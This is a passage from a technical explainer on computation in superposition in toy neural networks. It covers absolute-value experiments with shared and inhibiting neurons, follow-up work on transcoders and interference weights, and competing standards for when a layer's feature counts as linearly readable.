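Gurnee and colleagues give an example in which a probe seems to find a feature that the layer may never have computed. The layer stores "red" and "triangle" along perpendicular unit directions. The dot product with the sum of these directions is 2 for a red triangle, 1 for a red square or a blue triangle, and 0 for a blue square. A probe with a threshold of 1.5 therefore identifies every red triangle correctly. But the probe computes this AND by applying its threshold to the sum, which is all the layer supplies.

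If sums counted as computed features, every layer would compute infinitely many of them. One can read red + triangle, red + 2 × triangle, red + 3 × triangle and so on from the same two features without using any neurons.

A similar problem affects some nonlinear functions. If one neuron computes f₁ AND f₂ and the readouts also have access to f₁ and f₂, they can form "f₁ or f₂" as f₁ + f₂ − AND, and "exactly one of the two" as f₁ + f₂ − 2 AND. That gives three nonlinear functions, but the neuron computed only one of them. The count m′ should therefore include only functions that are not weighted sums of one another and the inputs. The 45 ANDs meet this condition, since each one is true on an input where all the others are false, and no weighted sum of the inputs can supply the missing value.

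### Copying through a ReLU layer

Sharing neurons is not enough either. Elhage and colleagues trained a version of the reconstruction model with ReLUs in the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The task is still to copy the input. In networks with ten features and five neurons, the features lined up with the neurons. As sparsity increased, the best networks went from one feature per neuron to several.

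This looks like computation with shared neurons, but the hidden ReLUs do no useful work. They only restrict how the layer can encode its features, and training gets around them where it can. When the researchers gave the hidden neurons biases, the biases all became positive. Two features with values between 0 and 1 show why this helps. If one neuron stores them as f₁ − f₂, a plain ReLU erases f₂ whenever it is the larger. With a bias of 1, the neuron returns

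ReLU(f₁ − f₂ + 1) = f₁ − f₂ + 1,

because the sum inside is never negative. The next layer can subtract the 1 and recover the antipodal code of a linear bottleneck. The neuron carries two features, but replacing its ReLU with a plain linear unit would not change the output on any input. It computes no new function, so m′ is zero.

Removing the biases did not prevent this in networks with enough features, because the trained networks simulated a bias by averaging over many features. Feature values are never negative, so small positive weights on many of them add a roughly constant amount to a neuron's input.

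The sign of a neuron's bias is thus a clue to what the neuron is doing. A large positive bias keeps it in its linear range, while a negative one makes it respond only when its combined input is large enough. In the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found large input weights and negative biases mainly in the first quarter of the layers, as their idealised model of phrase detection had predicted. This fits the view that those layers compute with shared neurons, but the evidence is indirect.

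A network that repeats its inputs after a delay is still only storing features, because every output is a value it has already received. Shi and colleagues discuss experiments by Sharma and colleagues (2026) in which recurrent networks, which carry an activation vector from one time step to the next, had to repeat each input after a fixed delay. The delay makes storage much harder, since with m features and a delay of τ steps, up to m(τ + 1) values are waiting for output at once. The best-studied solutions with a two-dimensional state kept five features without a delay, three with a delay of one step, two with two steps and only one with three or more. These are selected solutions, and many training runs ended in other arrangements.

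Elhage and colleagues considered the copying task a poor test for this reason, so they replaced it with computing the absolute value, which neurons cannot do while they stay in their linear range.

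## The absolute-value experiments

The absolute value |x| of a number is its size without its sign, so 0.7 and −0.7 both have the absolute value 0.7. Elhage and colleagues chose this function because two ReLU neurons compute it exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.7, the first neuron returns 0 and the second returns 0.7.

Their networks had to compute the absolute values of m features at once with d hidden neurons:

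h = ReLU(W₁x), y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Output i should equal |x_i|. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ separately, whereas the reconstruction model used one matrix for both steps. Each feature is zero with a set probability and is otherwise drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. Without negative values, the network would again only have to copy its input, because the absolute value of a positive number is the number itself. The loss is again the squared error weighted by importance.

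### Why the network needs its hidden ReLUs

If all the hidden neurons stayed in their linear range and the other features were zero, the value reaching output i before the final ReLU would be a straight-line function L(x_i), so L(0) would lie halfway between L(−1) and L(1). For the error to be below ½ at −1 and 1, where the correct answer is 1, L would have to exceed ½ at both points, and therefore also at 0, where the correct answer is 0. The final ReLU would not help, because it leaves positive numbers unchanged. The largest error would therefore be at least ½, which a network could match by outputting ½ for every input.

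The workaround from the copying task is also unavailable. The hidden neurons have no biases to shift them into their linear range, and they cannot simulate a bias by summing many features, because positive and negative values cancel on average.

When only one feature is active, a neuron without a bias responds to only one sign of it, since ReLU(ax) is zero either for all positive x or for all negative x. Computing each absolute value therefore takes at least two neurons. But one neuron would be enough if the input could also reach the output directly, as it can in most language models, because |x| = 2 ReLU(x) − x.

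### From one feature per neuron to many

In the first test, with three features and six neurons, each feature got two neurons of its own, one for each sign, and the outputs were exact. The weights match the formula only up to scale, because doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the output unchanged. The researchers therefore rescaled every neuron before plotting it.

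The main test used 100 features and 40 neurons, with the importance of feature i falling as 0.8^i. If features don't share neurons, 40 neurons can fully compute only 20 absolute values, because each value needs two. Elhage and colleagues trained networks at seven levels of sparsity and used charts of the weights to judge how many features each neuron served. The two middle columns of the table follow from the set-up.

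| Probability that a feature is nonzero | Average number of nonzero features | Inputs with two or more nonzero features | Neurons in the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% | one feature each |
| 0.3 | 30 | almost 100% | one feature each |
| 0.1 | 10 | over 99.9% | a few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | 3 | 81% | a few highly polysemantic, for features of low importance |
| 0.01 | 1 | 26% | more polysemantic neurons |
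| 0.003 | 0.3 | 4% | polysemantic neurons serve still more features |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5% | all highly polysemantic |

A small calculation shows why dense inputs favour complete pairs of neurons. If a feature is always active and has no neuron, the best constant output is ½, with a mean squared error of 1/12. One neuron reduces this only to 1/15, because no single output bias is right for both signs. A second neuron removes the remaining error. If the feature is rarely active, the best constant output is close to zero, and each of the two neurons removes about half of the error. It then becomes worthwhile for the network to give some features a single neuron, which computes the absolute value for only one sign.

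At intermediate sparsity, the same network contains both monosemantic neurons, which each respond to a single feature, and polysemantic ones. The monosemantic neurons mostly handle the most important features, while a small group of highly polysemantic neurons handles less important ones. Elhage and colleagues compared this to vision models, where earlier work had found layers of mostly pure neurons alongside some that represent additional features on a different scale.

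Many neurons also have one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with small weights. For example, a neuron might return ReLU(x₁ − ¼x₂). If only one feature is active at a time, x₁ can raise the activation to 1 but x₂ can raise it only to ¼, so every activation above ¼ comes from x₁. Someone who inspected only the strongest activations would think the neuron responds only to x₁. Researchers had already seen the same pattern in language models, where many neurons look interpretable at their strongest activations but respond more weakly to other things.

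The figure of 100 features is misleading because importance declines so steeply. The first 20 features carry 98.8% of the total importance, and the hundredth is less than a billionth as important as the first. When inputs are sparse, a network that gives the first 20 features two neurons each and ignores the rest therefore removes almost 99% of the weighted error, so sharing neurons between features can improve only the remaining 1% or so.

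The losses at different sparsity levels also don't show how much sharing helped. Elhage and colleagues point out that changing the sparsity changes the task itself. A network that always outputs 0 has a loss proportional to the probability that a feature is nonzero, so its loss falls a thousandfold from the first row of the table to the last, although it computes nothing. A fair test would hold the sparsity fixed and compare the trained network with one that handles 20 features perfectly.

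### Two features on one neuron

To find out how the sharing works, Elhage and colleagues examined one network with only a little superposition. Most of its weights computed absolute values in the expected way. A few neurons did something else, and the same two-neuron arrangement, which the researchers call asymmetric superposition with inhibition, appeared twice.

The simplest way to share a neuron between the two features is to use ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with an output weight of 1 to both outputs. This neuron can supply the positive half of |x₁| and the negative half of |x₂|, but each feature also interferes with the other's output at full strength. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron returns 1, which is correct for output 1, but output 2 also receives 1 when it should be 0. When x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, output 2 is correct and output 1 receives the unwanted 1.

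The trained network used unequal weights instead. In the paper's illustration, the input weights are (2, −½) and the output weights are (½, 2):

n₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

- For x₁ = 1, the neuron returns 2. Output 1 receives ½ × 2 = 1, which is correct, and output 2 receives 2 × 2 = 4 instead of 0.
- For x₂ = −1, the neuron returns ½. Output 2 receives 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct, and output 1 receives ½ × ½ = ¼ instead of 0.

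One leak has grown from 1 to 4 and the other has shrunk from 1 to ¼. Their product is still 1, as it is for any choice of weights. With input weights (a, −c), the correct output weights are 1/a and 1/c, and the leaks are a/c and c/a. Making the weights unequal can therefore shrink one leak only by enlarging the other.

A second neuron, n₂ = ReLU(x₁), cancels the large leak through a strongly negative weight to output 2, for example −5. For x₁ = 1, output 2 then receives 4 − 5 = −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0. Any weight of −4 or below gives 0, so the inhibition need not match the leak exactly. Only the leak of ¼ remains, with a squared error of 1/16. With equal weights, the same inhibiting neuron would leave a leak of 1.

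Without this inhibition, sharing a neuron brings no benefit. Suppose the inputs are so sparse that only one feature is active at a time, and the output weights can take any values, including smaller ones that weaken both the signal and the leak. For a shared neuron with input weights (a, −c), the smallest squared error at full strength, counting both the weakened signal and the leak, is c²/(a² + c²) for output 1 and a²/(a² + c²) for output 2. These add up to 1, the same error as a network that leaves out the negative half of |x₂|. If the two features differ in importance, the shared neuron's total error is a weighted average of the two importances, so it is never lower than the error from leaving out half of the less important feature.

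### What happens when both features are active

Two more neurons complete the two absolute values, one for the negative half of |x₁| and one for the positive half of |x₂|:

n₃ = ReLU(−x₁), n₄ = ReLU(x₂)

y₁ = ReLU(½n₁ + n₃), y₂ = ReLU(2n₁ + n₄ − 5n₂)

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct outputs | Outputs of this circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0, 1 | ¼, 1 |
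| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | ¾, 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1, 1 | 1¼, 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The largest error is ¼ when only one feature is active. When both are active, the second output is zero for three of the four sign combinations. If x₁ is positive, the inhibiting neuron suppresses output 2 whether or not x₂ is active. If both are negative, x₁ pushes the shared neuron's input below zero, so the neuron outputs nothing for x₂. An inhibiting weight of exactly −4 would fix the case (1, −1) but not the other two.

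The arrangement therefore depends on sparsity, as the antipodal code did. Its errors are also uneven, since output 1 is never off by more than ¼ but output 2 can disappear. This would suit a pair whose first feature is more important, although that importance also makes the frequent small leak into output 1 matter more.

### How many neurons are saved

On its own, the circuit above saves no neurons. It uses four, and computing the two absolute values separately also takes four and makes no errors. The shared neuron replaces two neurons, but the inhibiting neuron adds one back. The inhibiting neuron is ReLU(x₁), which could have supplied the positive half of |x₁| by itself.

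No choice of weights lets three neurons compute the absolute values of two features exactly, even when only one feature is active at a time.

1. No neuron responds to both signs of x₁, so one sign activates just one neuron, say neuron 1. One sign of x₂ likewise activates just one neuron. This cannot also be neuron 1, because the outputs could then not tell the two features apart, so call it neuron 2.
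2. The other sign of x₁ gives activations (0, p, q), and the other sign of x₂ gives (r, 0, t). Both q and t must be positive, since otherwise the two features would again produce the same pattern.
3. Now t(0, p, q) + qr(1, 0, 0) and q(r, 0, t) + tp(0, 1, 0) are both equal to (qr, tp, qt). The first is a sum of patterns that x₁ produces, and the second is a sum of patterns that x₂ produces.
4. Before its final ReLU, output 1 is a weighted sum of the activations (its bias must be zero if it is correct at every strength). This sum must be positive for the patterns of x₁ and at most zero for those of x₂, so it would have to be both for the same vector.

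A network can save neurons only with more features, when the neurons that inhibit one output also help compute others. One design uses 40 neurons for 100 features. The neurons form a circle. There are 200 pairs of neurons at most five steps apart, and each pair has another directly opposite. Each feature uses one pair and its opposite. The first pair receives the feature with weight 1 and responds to positive values, and the opposite pair receives it with weight −1 and responds to negative values. Each neuron therefore serves ten features. Each output gives its feature's own four neurons a weight of ½ and the other 36 a weight of −½.

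If a single feature is active with value v, exactly two neurons respond, each with |v|. The feature's own output is ½|v| + ½|v| = |v|. Any other feature's four neurons include at most one of these two, because opposite pairs are at least 15 steps apart and no two features share a pair. Every other output therefore receives at most ½|v| − ½|v| = 0. The network computes all 100 absolute values exactly with 40 neurons, as long as only one feature is active at a time.

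This design computes more new features than it has neurons (m′ > d), which is a stricter requirement than saving neurons. With 40 neurons, sharing becomes necessary from the 21st absolute value, but m′ exceeds d only from the 41st. The error is again high when features coincide. If two features that share no neurons are both at full strength, each of their outputs receives 1 from its own neurons and −1 from the other feature's, and all 100 outputs are zero. Features rarely coincide at the sparsest setting in the 2022 experiment, where about 95% of the inputs with any active feature have just one. However, a design that treats all features alike would risk errors in the important ones to compute others that hardly affect the loss. The trained networks at intermediate sparsity avoided this by giving the important features their own neurons.

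Elhage and colleagues report that sufficiently sparse networks represent more features than they have neurons and usefully approximate the absolute values. They do not say how many neurons their trained networks saved, or specify an accuracy that every output must reach. Whether such networks satisfy stricter definitions of computing in superposition depends on that accuracy.

### How far the task represents computation in general

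The paper describes the result as computation on data "represented in superposition". However, the features overlap only in the hidden layer, because the inputs and outputs are axis-aligned. Neither the inputs nor the outputs of a layer deep inside a real network would typically be axis-aligned.

The functions are also unusually simple, because each output depends on a single input. There are never more functions than inputs, and the features affect each other only because they share neurons. In the universal AND problem, by contrast, every output combines two inputs, and the number of outputs grows with the square of the number of features. Elhage and colleagues ask whether the absolute-value problem is representative of computation in superposition or "idiosyncratic", and which kinds of computation allow features to share neurons at all.

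Even in the network the researchers examined closely, the two arrangements of shared and inhibiting neurons leave a few weights unexplained. The researchers believe these weights act as small biases that apply only under certain conditions. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the mechanism as established only for the toy setting the researchers inspected.

### Later uses of the task

Several outside researchers published replications alongside the 2022 paper, mostly of the storage experiments. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) follows up more closely on the absolute-value experiments. It studies how vision models keep a feature from responding to the wrong images, and whether an image can strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time while containing nothing relevant to that feature.

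They trained networks to compute six absolute values with 12, 10, 8 or 6 neurons. Each feature was zero on 99% of inputs, and they kept the best of 1,000 training runs for each size. They then activated one feature at a time and recorded all its positive and negative contributions to each output through the hidden layer. With 12 neurons, each feature excited only its own output. With fewer neurons, each feature also excited and inhibited other features' outputs, but excitation outweighed inhibition only at its own. This suggests that networks generally use inhibition to share neurons in this task, not just in the two cases found in 2022.

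Hamblin and colleagues also tested every combination of the values −1, 0 and 1 for the six features. The network with 12 neurons made no errors. In the smaller networks, the error grew with the number of active features, as expected from the two-feature circuit above. Their appendix gives the range of the training values as 0 to 1, where the absolute value equals the input. This is probably a mistake for −1 to 1, since the largest network was also correct on negative inputs. Even the smallest network had as many neurons as functions, so the experiment shows that functions can share neurons, but not that a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons.

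A second task in the same paper shows why the inhibition is hard to interpret. The networks had to compute "exactly one of the two" for six pairs of features. Inhibition is part of this function. With enough neurons, one neuron signals that at least one feature of a pair is active, and another cancels this signal when both are. When the researchers reduced the number of neurons, inhibition also appeared between unrelated pairs. They could tell the two kinds of inhibition apart in these toy networks because they knew the correct functions, which nobody knows for a large vision model. Thaman, Rigg and colleagues report in *Experiments in Superposition* that they reproduced the 2022 computation results for several other nonlinear functions.

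*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) also uses absolute values, but to test transcoders. These are auxiliary networks that learn to predict a layer's output from its input while keeping few of their own units active. Researchers use them to explain what the layer computes, but a transcoder can predict the right outputs by a different method from the layer's. The absolute value makes a good test because the method for computing it is known in advance. Transcoders trained to imitate a perfect absolute-value function recovered the two ReLUs for each feature.

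The result changed when one particular input, with the first three features at 1 and the rest at 0, made up 5% of the data. A transcoder then learned an extra unit that activated on this input and produced all three outputs. Such a unit could add ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the three outputs. This equals 1 on the repeated input, so one active unit replaces three, and the transcoder is trained to keep few units active. But if x₂ falls to ½, this unit lowers all three outputs to ½, when only the second should change.

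Olah largely removed the extra unit by penalizing differences between the transcoder's derivatives and those of the true function. The false method can be detected from its derivatives because each true output depends on only one input. But Olah warns that a layer in superposition also has blurred derivatives, so a transcoder should not match that layer's derivatives perfectly. Olah stresses that the results are preliminary and leaves for "another day" how a network computes absolute values when it has too few neurons.

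*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), another note from the same summer, studies the 2022 paper's reconstruction model rather than its absolute-value task. It treats the model as a set of circuits that each copy one feature, and tries to distinguish the useful effective connections between features from the by-products of crowding, which it calls interference weights. In one experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful connections matched across two training runs, while the interference weights were unrelated. A harder version replaces copying with ReLU(Ax + v), where the matrix A mixes the features and v is a constant vector. Its narrow hidden layer is still linear, though, and each output has its own ReLU, so no two functions share a neuron. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports finding an interference weight in a trained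 transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

The −5 weight in the two-feature circuit shows why such weights matter for interpretation. It links x₁ to the absolute value of x₂, although the two are unrelated. The link is still useful, because removing it would restore the leak of 4.

A related training task replaces |x| with ReLU(x). The network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, for example, has 50 neurons for 100 such functions. If functions don't share neurons, each ReLU takes one neuron, whereas each absolute value takes two. A network that computes more ReLUs than it could without sharing therefore computes more functions than it has neurons.

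## When a feature counts as readable

Whether a layer has computed a feature depends on how accurately a readout must return it. A weighted sum of two Boolean features gives their AND to within ¼, so at that tolerance the AND would need no neurons. Researchers use four standards, and a layer can meet one but fail another.

All four concern Boolean features, a set of admissible inputs x, and the layer's activation vector a(x). A linear readout gives each input a score r·a(x) + c, where r is a vector of weights and c is a constant.

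### Four standards

Linear separability requires every input with the feature to score higher than every input without it:

r·a(x) < r·a(x′) whenever f(x) = 0 and f(x′) = 1.

Hänni and colleagues call this a weak linear representation. They adopt a stricter standard, ε-linear representation, in which the score must lie close to the feature's value on every admissible input:

|r·a(x) + c − f(x)| < ε.

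ReLU-linear representation is their name for the standard behind the 2022 storage experiments. It applies a ReLU to the scores of all m features and limits the average error:

E ‖f(x) − ReLU(Ra(x) + c)‖ < ε.

Here f(x) lists all the feature values, the rows of R are the readout vectors, and c lists their constants. The double bars denote the length of the error vector, which is the square root of the summed squared errors. E is the average over the data.

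Thresholding recovers a feature exactly if the score reaches a threshold θ when, and only when, the feature is active. If any readout and threshold are allowed, this is the same condition as separability, since a threshold can be placed between the scores for active and inactive cases. The test is stricter when the readout is fixed in advance. Borobia and colleagues, for example, use the dot product with the feature's own direction and set θ = ½. They contrast this with recovering the values themselves, which linear readouts cannot do exactly for every feature when there are more features than dimensions. Thresholding can still be exact in that case if each score stays on the correct side of θ.

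### The standards applied to the colour code

The colour code stores red, green and blue along three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Here each primary is either on or off. The table shows whether the code counts as readable under each standard as more primaries may be active together.

| | At most one active | At most two active | All three may be active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is red linearly separable? | yes | yes | no |
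| Smallest possible largest error of a linear readout | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average error after a ReLU | 0 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| Dot product with threshold ½ | exact | exact | wrong for white |

The third row uses dot products with the features' own directions. It assumes each primary is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, and excludes inputs with more active primaries than the column allows.

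With at most one primary active, the dot product with the red direction is 1 for red, 0 for black and −½ for green or blue. Multiplying it by ⅔ and adding 1/6 gives 5/6, 1/6 and −1/6. The correct scores are 1 for red and 0 for the others, so every score is off by 1/6. No linear readout has a smaller maximum error. Black's activation vector is the average of the three primaries' vectors, so its score must be the average of their scores. But black's correct score is 0, while the primaries' correct scores average ⅓, so at least one of the four scores must be off by 1/6 or more.

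Allowing two primaries to be active at once adds yellow and purple, whose dot products with red are ½, and cyan, whose dot product with red is −1. The best readout multiplies the dot product by ⅔ and adds ⅓. Its largest error is ⅓. For example, yellow scores ⅔ instead of 1.

When all three can be active at once, white and black have the same activation vector. Every readout is then wrong by at least ½ on one of them, and red is no longer separable. But the average error after the ReLU hardly changes, because white makes up only 0.1% of inputs.

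### How the standards relate

If ε is below ½, a threshold of ½ recovers the Boolean values exactly, because inactive features score below ε and active ones score above 1 − ε. Shi and colleagues conclude that the difference between approximate and exact readouts cannot by itself explain why published bounds on the width of such networks disagree.

The converse holds on any finite data set. For a given readout, let g be the gap between the lowest active score and the highest inactive one. Let w be the spread of scores within the active group or the inactive group, whichever is larger. After the best rescaling and shift, the largest error is

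w / (2(w + g)).

This error is below ½ whenever there is any gap. For red with at most two active primaries, the spread w is 1 and the gap g is ½, which gives the ⅓ in the table. An error of 0.1 requires a gap four times as wide as the spread. Separability requires only that a gap exist, while the ε-linear standard also sets a minimum size for the gap relative to the spread.

Small gaps arise easily when features vary in strength. Suppose a feature has its own dimension, its active values range from 0.001 to 1, and the readout only has to indicate whether it is active. The gap is 0.001 and the spread is 0.999, so the smallest error is 0.4995. Borobia and colleagues define separability for Boolean features, or for features whose active values have a fixed minimum, because no margin remains if active values can be arbitrarily small.

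They also measure how much noise a separable feature can withstand. The best linear readout tolerates any disturbance of the activation vector shorter than half the distance between the convex hull of the vectors with the feature and the convex hull of those without it. For red, this margin is ½ when at most one primary is active and ¼ when up to two are.

The ReLU-linear standard follows from the ε-linear one, because we can subtract ε from every score before applying the ReLU. The readout is then exactly 0 for every inactive feature and off by less than 2ε for every active one, so with s active features the error vector is shorter than 2ε√s. With ten active features and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.06. Without the ReLU, a million readouts that are each off by 0.01 have an error vector of length 10, which is larger than the √10, or about 3.2, from a decoder that always returns 0.

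The reverse implication fails, as the example of white shows. A small average error only limits how often a readout can go badly wrong. If the average error is ε, the error vector can have length ½ or more on at most a fraction 2ε of inputs, though the errors on those inputs can be large. On all other inputs, thresholding the scores at ½ gives the correct answer for every feature.

### Does the AND of separable features stay separable?

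Hänni and colleagues reject separability because later layers may be unable to compute with features that are only separable. They state a theorem, repeated by Shi and colleagues, that two features can each be separable even when no ReLU layer, however wide, makes either their AND or their OR separable.

The example uses all points (x₁, x₂) in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The first feature is active when x₁ > 0 and the second when x₂ > 0, so each coordinate separates its own feature. A ReLU layer followed by a linear readout has a maximum slope, so its score can change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two inputs. But the AND of the two features changes from false to true between points that are arbitrarily close together. According to the proof sketch, separating the AND would therefore require an unlimited slope.

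This last step is wrong, because separability requires no minimum gap. Three neurons separate the AND in this example:

min(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The first two terms add up to x₂, and the third lowers the result to x₁ when x₁ is smaller. The minimum is positive exactly when both coordinates are. The slope argument does prove that no such layer makes the AND ε-linear for any ε below ½, because the score would have to rise from below ε to above 1 − ε over an arbitrarily short distance.

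The theorem itself becomes correct with a small change to the example. Let the second feature be active when x₂ ≥ 0, so that it includes the boundary, and leave the first as it was. Suppose some layer and readout separate the AND. Then there is a value t such that false inputs score at most t and true inputs at least t. Now consider two points:

- At (0, ½) the AND is false, because x₁ is not positive. Its score is at most t. Points slightly to the right are true and score at least t, and the score has no jumps, so the score at (0, ½) must be exactly t.
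- At (½, 0) the AND is true, so its score is at least t. Points slightly below are false and score at most t, so this score must also be exactly t.

A false input and a true input then have the same score, which contradicts separability. The points (0, −½) and (−½, 0) give the same contradiction for the OR. The proof uses only the continuity of the score, so it also applies to deep ReLU networks.

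The repaired theorem depends on inputs that lie exactly on a boundary or arbitrarily close to it, so it never applies to a finite data set. If the scores u₁ and u₂ separate the two features at zero, then min(u₁, u₂) separates their AND, and three neurons can always compute that minimum.

Separability can be too weak a test in practice because it allows the gap between active and inactive scores to be very small. Suppose two features each have a score of δ when active and −δ when inactive, and the inputs include every combination. Then (δ, δ) and (−δ, δ) are only 2δ apart, but the AND is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. To return the AND to within ε, the layer and its readout together need a slope of at least (1 − 2ε)/(2δ). For δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this slope is 400, and it can amplify noise in the scores by the same factor.

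Neurons that add their inputs can also get AND wrong when the gap between active and inactive scores is small. Suppose one input has scores of 1 and −0.1, so only its first feature is active, and another has scores of 0.1 and 0.1, so both features are active. The first input has the larger sum, 0.9 compared with 0.2, even though the AND is true only for the second. Taking the minimum of the two scores avoids this error but uses three neurons for a single pair. The shared-neuron design for 45 ANDs uses sums, so its inputs must be close to 0 or 1.

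### Why ε-linear features compose

Let u₁ and u₂ now be scores within ε of two Boolean features. Hänni and colleagues prove that two neurons, one reading each feature, suffice to represent both the AND and the OR with some larger error. The readouts printed in their sketch add the two activations without halving them and can be wrong by about ¾. With n₁ and n₂ for the activations, the halved versions are

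AND ≈ ½(n₁ + n₂) − ¼, OR ≈ ½(n₁ + n₂) + ¼.

Their errors are at most ¼ + ε, which is below ½ if ε is below ¼. But a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂ achieves the same accuracy without any neurons, so this version involves no real computation.

A single neuron does better. For ε below ½, ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1) returns the AND with an error below 2ε:

- If both features are active, the sum inside lies within 2ε of 1.
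- If one is active, it lies within 2ε of 0.
- If neither is active, it is negative, and the neuron returns exactly 0.

In a chain of such neurons, the error bound can double at each step, from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, so exact recovery is no longer guaranteed after the third step. Hänni and colleagues mention that a wider layer can keep the error at ε and leave its construction as an exercise. One way to compute the AND is to take the minimum of the two scores, which uses three neurons. If both features are active, both scores are within ε of 1, so the minimum is too. Otherwise at least one score is below ε and neither is below −ε, so the minimum is within ε of 0. A fourth neuron gives the OR with the same accuracy by computing the larger score, u₂ + ReLU(u₁ − u₂).

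Two neurons can even remove the error completely. The difference

ReLU((u − ε)/(1 − 2ε)) − ReLU((u − 1 + ε)/(1 − 2ε))

is exactly 0 for every u below ε and exactly 1 for every u above 1 − ε. Its slope in between is 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 for ε = 0.1 but 500 for ε = 0.499. Features with a small ε are therefore easy to clean up, while features that are barely separable require large weights. All of these circuits give each pair or each feature its own neurons, so they show that ε-linear features compose but not that they do so in superposition.

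### Worst-case and average error

Hänni and colleagues write that future results "could call for revising" their choice of the ε-linear standard, for instance if real networks turn out to use some nonlinear features. Shi and colleagues add that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value to any particular tolerance.

The case for an average-error standard is that training minimises an average loss. If each primary in the colour code is active on 1% of inputs, white occurs once in a million inputs. Training would do little to correct an error that rare, and the error would hardly affect the network's performance. Yet including white among the possible inputs makes all three primaries unreadable by the separability and ε-linear standards.

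Average error depends on the data. With dot products and ReLUs, the colour code has an average error of about 0.0002 when each primary is active on 1% of inputs and 0.48 when each is active on half of them, even though the code and the readouts are the same. Borobia and colleagues show that, for a given code, separability depends only on which combinations can occur and on the smallest active value, so it does not change with these frequencies.

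Averaging over features can hide failures too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained their network of 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions under the usual squared error. It learned half of them almost perfectly and did not learn the rest. On positive inputs, the mean squared error was close to 0 for the first half and about 1/3 for the second, so the overall average of about 1/6 matched neither half. Requiring a minimum R² for each feature would expose this failure.

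When the loss raised errors to a power above 2 instead of squaring them, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well. This held for every exponent tested, from 2.5 to 8. The standard deviation of the error across functions was 3–5% of its mean, compared with almost 100% under squared error.

Borobia and colleagues found a similar effect on separability in small networks with twice as many features as neurons. For each network, they calculated how many features could be active at once with every feature still separable in the neurons' pre-ReLU inputs. After training with the fourth power of the error, the number was about four with 50 neurons and ten with 400. For untrained random codes, it was about three and eight. After training with squared error, it was at most one at every width, so the worst feature was less readable than with no training. These are worst cases over all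 combinations of Boolean features, whereas the networks were trained on features of varying strength.

Averaging a higher power of the error gives more weight to large errors. Suppose a readout is wrong by 1 on one input in 10,000 and exact on the rest. The square root of its mean squared error is 0.01, the fourth root of its mean fourth-power error is 0.1, and the eighth root of its mean eighth-power error is 0.32. As the exponent grows, the result approaches the largest error, 1, which the ε-linear standard limits.

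Another compromise is to require accuracy ε on all but a small fraction of inputs. Hänni and colleagues do this in their theorem on deep networks, which allows failures on a negligible fraction of the admissible inputs.

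## Why interference harms computation more than storage

A storage readout recovers the value of a feature that the layer already carries. A neuron that computes an AND has to respond to a combination of features, and its ReLU acts on the interference before any readout can average it out. The same overlap between features can therefore be harmless in storage but make a computation fail. The number of extra neurons needed to compensate depends on the feature directions, the design of the layer and the number of layers that follow.

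### A good store can lose the AND

The one-dimensional code h = f₁ − f₂ stores two sparse Boolean features almost perfectly, yet h is 0 both when neither feature is active and when both are. A network of any size that receives only h gives the same output in these two cases. The correct AND is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the output is wrong by at least ½ in one of them.

Sparsity improves the store but makes the AND harder to recover. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. If h is 1 or −1, the AND is certainly 0. If h is 0, the best estimate of the AND is the probability that both features are active rather than neither, which is p²/(p² + (1−p)²). The score of this estimate is

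R² = 2p³ / [(1 + p)(1 − 2p + 2p²)].

When p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the stored features become easier to read, but the best possible score for the AND falls from 0.002 to 0.000002. The AND is true only on the inputs where the store makes errors.

Averaging the error over all inputs would hide this loss. With p = 0.01, a network that always outputs 0 gets the AND right on 99.99% of inputs. The loss matters when the rare combination is important, as the phrase "social security" is for a language model.

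Other one-dimensional codes keep the AND. The table compares three codes at p = 0.01.

| Code h | Score for each stored feature | Score for the AND |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ − f₂ | 0.99, with one ReLU each | 0.000002 at best |
| f₁ + f₂ | ½ at best | 1, with one ReLU |
| f₁ + 2f₂ | 1, with three ReLUs for f₁ and two for f₂ | 1, with one ReLU |

The sum f₁ + f₂ gives the AND as ReLU(h − 1), but when only one feature is active it doesn't show which. The code f₁ + 2f₂ gives the four possible inputs four different values, from 0 to 3, so it loses nothing. The AND is then ReLU(h − 2). Reading f₁ takes more work, because its value has to rise at 1, fall at 2 and rise again at 3:

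f₁ = ReLU(h) − 2 ReLU(h − 1) + 2 ReLU(h − 2).

Crowding alone therefore does not destroy the AND. A code loses the AND when it gives the same activations to inputs that storage does not need to distinguish, and training for storage alone does not prevent this.

### Interference at the threshold

Now suppose that the code keeps all combinations of features distinct, and that a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) from two imperfect readouts. With one active feature, the neuron is exactly at its threshold, so positive interference passes through in full and negative interference is removed. Changing the bias to −1.5 removes positive interference of up to ½ as well. Doubling the output then restores the value 1 for a true AND, but also doubles the interference in that output. Once the interference exceeds ½, the neuron can produce a positive output when only one feature is active.

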